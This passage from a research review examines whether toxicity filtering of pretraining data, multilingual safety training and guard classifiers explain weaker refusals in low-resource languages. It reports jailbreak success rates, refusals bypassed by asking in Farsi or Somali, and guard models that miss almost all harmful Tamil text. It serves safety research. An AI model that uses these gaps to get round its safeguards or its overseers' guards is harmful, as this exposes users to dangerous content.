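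Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training text came from 4chan, and larger shares made them more toxic again. Li and colleagues think a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also suppresses those concepts. In a tiny artificial model, they found that a rare pattern overlapped less with others as they added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity also detected toxicity slightly better after training with 25% 4chan text.

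The researchers also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% against the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The test used only 200 requests, so the gap could be due to chance.

These results don't justify leaving a corpus unfiltered. The researchers chose how much 4chan text to add, and 10% is more than double Mendu and colleagues' estimate of the share of harmful pages on the English web. 4chan also differs from C4 in its slang and conversation as well as its toxicity, so Olmo-1B might have learned something useful from a polite forum too.

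### Training only on safe text

The results of *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) partly agree with those of Li and colleagues, although the paper is often taken as evidence for the opposite approach. The researchers trained English models with 1.7 billion parameters, using classifiers to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). After the same safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, and tested them again.

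The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third on adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful pages rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why certain acts are wrong | 20.0% |
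| Plus warning tags on harmful text, used to steer answers | about 8% |

Filtering alone therefore made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model wasn't trained on any harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. But keeping only pages rated 0 is an extreme filter, which probably also removes war reporting and much writing about history. The result is weak evidence about a filter that deletes only the worst 1% of pages.

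The gains came from text that discusses harm, and such text need not be toxic. This supports Mendu and colleagues' advice to keep such pages. Li and colleagues' model may have learned something from 4chan that it could also have learned from a careful explanation of why a slur is offensive.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same size trained on 600 billion tokens, with the rewritten pages and refusals added from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any safety training, the model trained without this material was the least safe, and those given it after 20% or 60% were the safest under ordinary use. No model was trained on unfiltered text, so the study shows that adding rewritten pages and refusals makes a model safer than filtering alone, but not whether adding raw toxic text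 would.

This method has the same limitation in low-resource languages as Arnett and colleagues' rewriting. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which would probably write poor Hausa or Quechua.

### Why filtering works better for knowledge

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering worked well against hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering's effect depends on what it is meant to prevent. A model can't give a laboratory protocol it never learned, but it needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. Toxic text may therefore help a model learn what to avoid, while a model trained on a dangerous protocol mostly just learns the protocol. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the experiments so far.

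Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse questions about medicine, their harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Models that had never seen the medical tokens learned to refuse at least as well as unfiltered ones. Removing whole documents worked less well than removing only those tokens. They think a model can easily tell an unfamiliar subject from a familiar one. Recognising toxicity is harder, because insults use words the model has also seen in harmless sentences.

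The case for filtering is stronger for image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models produce more unsafe images as the share of unsafe images in their training data rises, and that filtering barely reduces image quality. But even with no unsafe images in the training data, 9.6% to 23.1% of the output was unsafe, depending on the setup. The models could apparently assemble unsafe images from safe parts. Further training on only safe images also made every version less safe. A language model could similarly build an insult from ordinary words, though this may be easier or harder with text than with images.

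### Worse service for minority dialects

Toxicity filters can also make a model worse at handling the speech of particular groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an English model. One method trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two guided its choice of words, and one generated ten answers and kept the least toxic.

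They then measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets (higher is worse). One of the guiding methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The other guiding method, at its strongest, raised that ratio to nearly 400.

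Xu and colleagues also gave the detoxified models the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety of English and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The crowdworkers found that the detoxified models stayed on topic less well when the tweet was in African American English.

The researchers blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. These methods change a finished model rather than its training data, but a corpus filter trained on the same labels would make the same mistakes. Dodge and colleagues found a similar bias in C4's word blocklist.

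A Swahili classifier whose annotators all come from Nairobi might do the same to coastal dialects. The damage could be worse than in English, because a model has far less Swahili text to learn a dialect from.

### Insults that appear only in translation

The only controlled evidence here from languages other than English comes from machine translation. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) had a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters translate 472,991 harmless English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences were built from templates; one example is "I am a disabled parent." They used the Toxicity-200 word lists to find translations that contained a toxic word. In one case, "I'm a gangly child" became a Catalan sentence in which the child is a bastard.

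The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% and averaged 0.36%. It was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of the six are low-resource by the researchers' definition, which is based on the number of translated sentence pairs.

These rates depend on the quality of the word lists. The researchers left out languages in which more than 5% of translations matched, assuming that the lists were faulty. They also left out 27 others, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, because their software couldn't separate the words reliably. Native speakers confirmed about 94% of the matches in Kinyarwanda but only 41% in Simplified Chinese. Differences between languages also don't show that toxic training data caused the insults. The model sometimes mistranslated a word and sometimes invented one with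 little connection to the English sentence.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the training data directly by training small translation models from scratch for eight language pairs. A filter removed every sentence pair with different numbers of listed toxic words in its two halves, such as a polite English sentence paired with an obscene translation. The table shows the number of toxic items found in the output using the word lists, and translation quality on chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

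| English into | Toxic items, unfiltered | Toxic items, filtered | Quality, unfiltered | Quality, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 129 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 360 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 1 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 0 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| French | 7,168 | 966 | 46.4 | 62.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 70 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 247 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
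| Western Persian | 700 | 80 | 48.2 | 48.3 |

Filtering cut the total by 89%, with almost no loss of quality. The improvement in quality in French probably reflects an error or a failed training run, since all three filtered French models scored about 63. A much looser filter had little effect in most languages and raised the count by about a fifth in Basque and Western Persian. Random variation between training runs may explain some of that, but it is far too small to explain a fall of 80% or more.

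The researchers used the same word lists to filter the data and to count the insults, so insults missing from the lists could have remained just as common and gone uncounted. The filter also targeted bad translations, so it kept sentence pairs with an insult on both sides. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mismatched pairs cause added insults, but weaker evidence about what ordinary toxic pages do to a language model.

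CCAligned had the worst results of the sentence-pair datasets in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, so anyone who trains a translation system on it would do well to remove the mismatched pairs.

### Gambling and pornographic phrases in ordinary answers

Spam can also leave traces in a model's vocabulary and perhaps in its answers. In 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o came from pornography and gambling sites. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts attributed these tokens to poor data cleaning.

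*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) describes a test of this explanation, in which adding spam to open datasets reproduced the tokens found in GPT's vocabulary. It also estimates that 2% to 3% of the Chinese content in open datasets such as mC4 is polluted. Zhang and colleagues measured a far higher share of gambling phrases in mC4, but they counted only longer tokens.

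In 2026, similar phrases appeared in answers to unrelated requests. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described Chinese gambling phrases in messages and code from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Another user, in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, translated some of these phrases, including one that advertises withdrawals from a lottery site. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a developer reported getting such text instead of working commands to update patients' insurance details.

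These posts show that the phrases appeared, but not why. The problem seems to occur mostly when a model passes a command to another program, and one user could no longer reproduce it after removing two settings. A reply in *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* says that models from other companies do the same and calls it a kind of hallucination. Spam in the training data is very likely part of the cause, since the model must have learned the phrases somewhere, but a fault in how the model writes commands could trigger them.

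Spam in very small languages is less likely to cause this problem. A vocabulary has a limited size, so a Wolof advertising phrase would rarely be common enough across the whole training set to become a token.

### How far the English results carry over

The English results probably apply best to languages that have plenty of text but weak filters. At 1,000 tokens each, FineWeb2's 20 million Hindi documents contain about 20 billion tokens, as much as Li and colleagues' smallest training set. A model trained on that much Hindi could well become more toxic in Hindi if a large share of the text were toxic.

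The English figures are a poor guide for the smallest languages because the quantities are so different. Li and colleagues added roughly two billion tokens of 4chan text to reach 10%. A language with 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each has only ten million tokens. If 4% of them were harmful, the training data would include about 400,000 harmful tokens from that language, 5,000 times fewer than in the 4chan experiment. The model would then learn about abuse mostly from larger languages, and filtering the small one might change very little.

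Harmful behaviour can also spread between languages. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on a small toxic dataset in one language made a model unsafe in others. That training came after pretraining and was deliberately harmful, so scattered toxic pages in pretraining data would presumably have a much weaker effect. Still, the result is a reason to judge filtering in a small language by how the model behaves in other languages as well.

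Toxic text may also be less useful in low-resource languages than in English. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, and helped only after the model was corrected. If safety training works less well in Hausa than in English, toxic Hausa text could make a model more toxic without bringing the later benefit. But a model may learn to recognise abuse largely from English, in which case removing the Hausa examples would have little effect on that ability.

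The effect of junk text on general ability is just as uncertain. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model eventually reached a lower loss when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of the filtered versions. This result required a large enough model and long enough training, and the paper tested filters that select for quality, not safety. A few hundred pages of spam could also matter more in a corpus of only 1,000 documents.

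No experiment discussed here varied the amount of toxic text in one low-resource language while keeping the rest of a multilingual training set the same. Such an experiment would be affordable at a small scale, since each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips. Researchers could train several models of that size with different amounts of toxic Swahili text, give them all the same safety training, and have Swahili speakers rate the answers without knowing which model produced them.

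## Weaker refusals in low-resource languages and their causes

Models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. The possible causes are weakly filtered pretraining text, safety training that covers few languages, the model's poor understanding of the request, and weak classifiers screening the finished model's inputs and outputs.

### How large the gap is

*Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) mentions a test in which an OpenAI model refused to write terrorist recruitment propaganda in English but wrote it when asked in Farsi. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that safety training in English carried over only partly to other languages in four widely used models. On MultiJail, a test set from the same period made up of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages, models gave harmful answers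 about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews MultiJail and 36 other benchmarks. In S-Eval, a later benchmark, safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili. That gap is much smaller than MultiJail's, though the models did poorly on the S-Eval prompts even in Chinese.

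In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models 572 plain harmful requests in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of requests in languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, 78.9% in those that make up 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in the six that make up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

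In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested the same three models and a fourth on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of the three shared models refused. The two studies used different requests and judges, so refusal rates can be compared reliably only within each study.

| Model | Ten high-resource languages (Aziz and colleagues) | Six low-resource languages (Aziz and colleagues) | English (Dahir) | Somali (Dahir) |
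|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 96% | 25% |

These models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a laptop. Larger ones seem to do better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili) and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, and on average every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. About a third of the prompts were attempts to trick the models, and these succeeded more often outside English, so the gap for plain requests was probably smaller. But on a single kind of harm, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

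Newer models vary just as much. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models that could call outside tools, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When models answered harmful requests directly, without calling a tool, 138 of 6,868 answers (2.0%) were harmful. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful direct answers in any language, while Gemma-4-31B gave them to 24.5% of such requests in Igbo. The 2.0% figure excludes requests for which the model called a tool.

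Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model released in February 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian, and reported almost no gap between languages in its handling of harmful requests. The model responded harmlessly to between 99.11% (English) and 99.87% of them. It refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects more often in Arabic and Hindi (about 1.1%) than in English (0.37%). All seven languages have plenty of text online, so these results are weak evidence about low-resource languages such as Hausa or Khmer.

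Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages but gives only averages across them, for harmful requests in general. The rate of harmless responses was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% on the company's website, where the model also receives written safety instructions. One language could score well below the 94.67% average. For example, if each language had the same number of requests and six of them scored 96.5%, the seventh would score about 84%.

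A good average safety score for a language may not reflect how people use it. In IndoSafety, another benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages, and only seven focused on low-resource languages.

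Machine translation adds further error. LinguaSafe reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations before correction and 12% after. A model may fail to refuse a garbled request because the translation lost the harmful meaning.

### Safety training in few languages

Safety training uses examples of good and bad answers, most of them in English. The simplest explanation for the gap is therefore that models have been trained on few or no refusals in Swahili or Somali.

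*MPO* (2025) translated 100 safety questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into other languages and measured how strongly three models favoured the preferred answer. The preference was much weaker in lower-resource languages, and it correlated to some extent with how often the models gave harmful answers in each language.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with versions whose refusal behaviour researchers had removed. Both versions of a model learned from the same pretraining text, so differences between them mostly reflect safety training. In most of the five non-English languages tested, safety training reduced harmful answers less than in English but did more damage to answers to harmless questions. Thai, the only one of the five that Llama officially supports, did comparatively well in Llama 3.3. However, a small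 reduction can also occur because a model writes the language badly. The version without refusals then already gives fewer harmful answers, so safety training has fewer to remove.

More coverage of low-resource languages in safety training may not be enough. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a model on translated safety examples made it less harmful when the examples were in high-resource languages, but brought little or no improvement when they were in low-resource languages. Poor translations may be partly to blame. A model may also need to be fairly proficient in a language before it can learn from safety examples in it, in which case the problem starts in pretraining.

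Other researchers have looked inside models to see whether refusals in different languages depend on the same mechanism. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless prompts from the average list for harmful ones gives a direction, and how far a prompt lies along that direction is its score. Models tend to refuse prompts with high scores.

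*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests whether a refusal direction taken from one language also controls refusals in others, and reports that directions from English and three other languages do so almost perfectly. This suggests that English safety training can carry over to other languages without separate examples for each.

The title limits the finding to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably, so it provides little evidence about languages where refusals fail. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that the original study included only one truly low-resource language, Yoruba, where transfer was limited. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model refused at least fairly well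 worked broadly, but those from languages in which it refused very poorly did not reliably control refusals in any language.

Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that models may need only a small adjustment to improve their refusals in low-resource languages. They used the direction from ten high-resource languages to strengthen refusals in the six low-resource ones, but only for prompts that a simple classifier judged harmful. They set the classifier's cut-off with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. If a few dozen examples per language can produce that gain, the models must have carried over a good deal from their training in high-resource languages.

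### Poor understanding of the request

A model can also fail to refuse because it doesn't understand the request. Dahir's study is the best evidence for this, because he separated harmful answers from unclear ones, such as those that were incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language. He also asked the models 50 harmless Somali questions and judged the answers himself, as a native speaker. The table shows how the models responded in Somali.

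| Model | Refused harmful requests | Gave harmful help | Gave an unclear answer | Gave a helpful answer to a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |

Across all four models, 273 of the 400 answers to harmful Somali requests were unclear and 30 were harmful, compared with 21 harmful answers in English. Llama's refusal rate was 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English, but its rate of harmful answers was only 12 points higher. Only nine of the 30 harmful Somali answers were coherent passages of Somali, so the total overstates the danger. All nine came from Gemma, the model most proficient in Somali.

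Aziz and colleagues recorded only whether a model refused. The three models they tested are among Dahir's four, so many of the non-refusals they found in Khmer or Yoruba may also have been useless text. The two studies are consistent if small models often neither refuse nor help.

Failure to understand the prompts can't fully explain the weaker refusals. Aziz and colleagues scored low-resource prompts along the direction derived from high-resource languages. The scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with a ROC AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model seldom refused. The models evidently represented these requests as harmful but still didn't refuse them. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower overall, which may put them below the threshold for refusal.

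A model might pass this test without understanding the whole request. For example, it might give a Sinhala sentence a high score only because it recognises a word for "bomb". The classifiers did transfer well to two other safety benchmarks for Gemma, with a balanced accuracy of at least 90%, but much less well for Llama. The models can probably identify the general subject of most requests, but they may not be able to write a useful answer.

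Ivanova's finding that directions from the weakest languages don't work can be consistent with this. She took directions from those languages, while Aziz and colleagues applied a direction from high-resource languages to prompts in low-resource ones. A model could place Yoruba prompts roughly correctly along a direction learned from English and still separate them too weakly for them to yield a good direction themselves.

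Limited language ability explains weaker refusals less well as models improve. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refused in only 65.5% of their direct responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole, partly because they couldn't understand or answer. The two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters refused in about 97% of responses, and none of their responses was an evasion about language. Yet Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers in Igbo far more often than the average model. A model that can't write Igbo can't write harmful answers in it, so better language skills can make answers more dangerous unless refusals also improve.

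### Unfiltered pretraining text

The languages with the weakest refusals are mostly ones whose pretraining text was not filtered for toxicity. These languages also have the fewest safety examples and the least text overall, so the pattern fits all three explanations equally well.

Unfiltered pretraining text could plausibly weaken refusals. A model trained on many abusive Hausa forum posts and few careful discussions of harm may treat an abusive request as ordinary Hausa. But none of the evaluations described here measured the toxicity of a model's pretraining text in each language and compared it with how often the model refused harmful requests in that language.

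The way models fail doesn't suggest that toxic text is the cause either. Most of the Somali failures were incoherent or in the wrong language, as one would expect from models trained on too little Somali text of any kind. Filtering also doesn't easily explain the difference between Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B in Igbo. The web has little Igbo text, and both models presumably learned from much of it. Unless one developer filtered Igbo far more carefully, the difference more likely comes from their later training.

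The English experiments also make the effect of filtering hard to predict. Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made a model slightly less safe, and that adding text that explains harm helped much more. If this holds in other languages, the lack of good writing about abuse harms a Hausa model's safety more than the abuse in its training text does. A filter can't add that writing, and a crude one would delete some of the little that exists.

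Apertus allows a rough check of whether missing filters weaken refusals, because its developers filtered Polish for toxicity but not Russian, a related language with far more text. If missing filters do weaken refusals, Apertus should refuse less reliably in Russian than the amount of Russian text would suggest. That result would be interesting, but its absence would prove little, because the Polish filter may have removed little real abuse. Outsiders couldn't run even this check on most commercial models. Anthropic, for example, states that it cleaned Claude Fable 5.1's training data with methods including deduplication and classification, but the description doesn't name the languages.

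Unfiltered text is therefore the least supported of the four explanations, partly because so few people have studied it. It could still matter in languages that have a lot of web text, much of it abusive, and no filter.

### Weak guard classifiers

Many products supplement the model's refusals with a guard classifier. It checks the user's request before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and can block either. It does much the same job as a toxicity classifier for corpora, but runs during each conversation.

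Guard models often fail in smaller languages. Mustafa and Wu describe RabakBench, which tested 13 guards on the languages of Singapore: Singlish (a local English-based creole), Malay, Tamil and Chinese. WildGuard, a free guard model, had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish but 2.32% on Tamil. An F1 that low means that precision or recall was at most 2.32%. Precision is unlikely to fall so far on a test set with plenty of harmful text, so WildGuard must have missed almost all the harmful Tamil.

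Training data is an obvious reason. DuoGuard's initial training examples were 81.4% English, and the rest were French, Spanish and German. Its developers claim support for 29 languages but tested it in four. PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples cover 17 languages, but 77% of them are machine translations.

But the amount of text in a language doesn't determine the result. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese, even though there is an enormous amount of Chinese text online. In a contest to detect hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, the best system for Bodo, the smallest of the four languages, had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for English. The organisers attribute this to the Bodo dataset, whose annotators agreed with each other far more often than the English ones did. Good labels can evidently make up for a shortage of text, at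 least on a single well-defined task.

Guards can also fail by blocking too much. One kind flags any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and in a test it blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. A product with such a guard would look very safe in Bengali if testers counted only harmful answers.

Developers don't always test guard models on harmful text in languages other than English. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the multilingual test of two guard models consists of general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. This shows that the models can read those languages, but a model that answers a biology question correctly could still miss a threat phrased in slang.

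Weak guards can't explain the gaps that Dahir and Aziz and colleagues measured, because they tested models without guards. Anthropic also ran its harmful-request tests without the extra classifiers it uses in its products. Guards determine how many of a model's harmful answers reach the user, and a guard that works poorly in Tamil would let through most of the harmful answers in Tamil.

### Why the safeguards fail together

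Developers often describe safeguards as layers, each catching some of what the others miss. This works best if the layers fail on different requests. In low-resource languages they are likely to fail on the same ones, because they all depend on people labelling harmful text in the language. Corpus builders need the labels to train toxicity filters, model developers need them to teach refusals, and guard model developers need them to train guards to recognise harmful requests. Without labels in Wolof, for example, all three have to rely on what they built for English carrying over.

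Nicholas and Bhatia explain that nobody supplies the labels because better text and test sets in small languages would benefit every company, not just the one that made them, and the markets are often small. The work is also expensive. Mustafa and Wu note that a hate-speech dataset for 15 African languages required more than 20 institutions and still contains fewer than 200 hateful examples in some of the languages.

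As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmful answer reaches a user only if the data filter, the safety training and the guard all fail. Each fails 10% of the time in a high-resource language and 50% of the time in a low-resource one.

| Invented case | Each safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Large language, independent failures | 10% | 0.1% |
| Small language, independent failures | 50% | 12.5% |
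| Small language, failures on exactly the same requests | 50% | 50% |

Each of the three safeguards fails five times as often in the small language, so harmful answers are 125 times as common even if the failures are independent. If all three safeguards miss the same requests, for instance because the requests use slang the developers didn't know, the second and third catch nothing that the first one missed.

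Averages across languages can hide how much weaker safeguards are in a small language. Suppose a harmful request succeeds only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time in a large language and 50% of the time in a small one. If 90% of harmful requests are in the large language, each safeguard fails 14% of the time overall. Multiplying the three averages suggests that 0.27% of harmful requests succeed. The true figure is 1.34%, even if the safeguards fail independently within each language, and 93% of those successes are in the small language.

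Real safeguards are more complicated than this. A data filter removes text before training rather than blocking individual requests, and English filtering may protect Hausa speakers too if the model would otherwise have learned the dangerous facts from English. Failures may also coincide less often than in the table's last row, since a guard and a model trained by different companies will sometimes handle different slang.

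The way companies arrange their safeguards can make them more dependent on each other. OpenAI reports using small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should examine. If the classifier doesn't recognise a harmful request in Lao, the request never reaches the reasoning model.

Safety tests can fail in the same way, because researchers often use a language model to judge the answers. In the joint government test, the model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 15.0% of Telugu answers, often because the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. But disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and below 5% in Kiswahili, so a lack of data isn't the only cause.

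### Isolating the effect of pretraining text

To find out how much unfiltered text contributes, researchers would have to vary it separately from safety training. They could train four versions of a multilingual model that differ only in their training data for one language. Two would learn from unfiltered text in that language and two from filtered text. Within each pair, one would receive safety training only in English and the other would also receive it in that language.

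Filtering removes text, and a model trained on less text may understand requests less well. The researchers would therefore have to replace each deleted page with a harmless page of similar length and type, so that all the versions are trained on the same amount of text. They should also train a fifth version on data that includes a lot of abusive text. If even that version refused as often as the others, the test would probably be too insensitive to detect a smaller effect.

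A low-resource language would be an awkward choice because it lacks the accurate filter the experiment needs. The researchers could instead use Korean, which has many speakers to label text and little in common with English, and cut its share of the training data to roughly that of Swahili. Once they knew whether filtering mattered, they could pay Swahili speakers to label enough text to repeat the experiment on a smaller scale.

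Speakers of the language would sort the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear text, as Dahir did. They would also rate answers to harmless questions. If unfiltered text weakens refusals, the versions trained on filtered text should give harmful help less often while answering harmless questions equally well. If coverage is the main problem, adding safety examples in the language should help much more than filtering. If all the versions mostly produce unclear text, the model is too weak in the language to test either explanation, and the researchers would need a larger model.

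Researchers would need about 1,600 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 45% to 50%. They would also have to train each version several times, since refusal rates can differ by a few percentage points between training runs on the same data. They should test the models first without a guard, then with one to see how many of the remaining harmful answers it catches.
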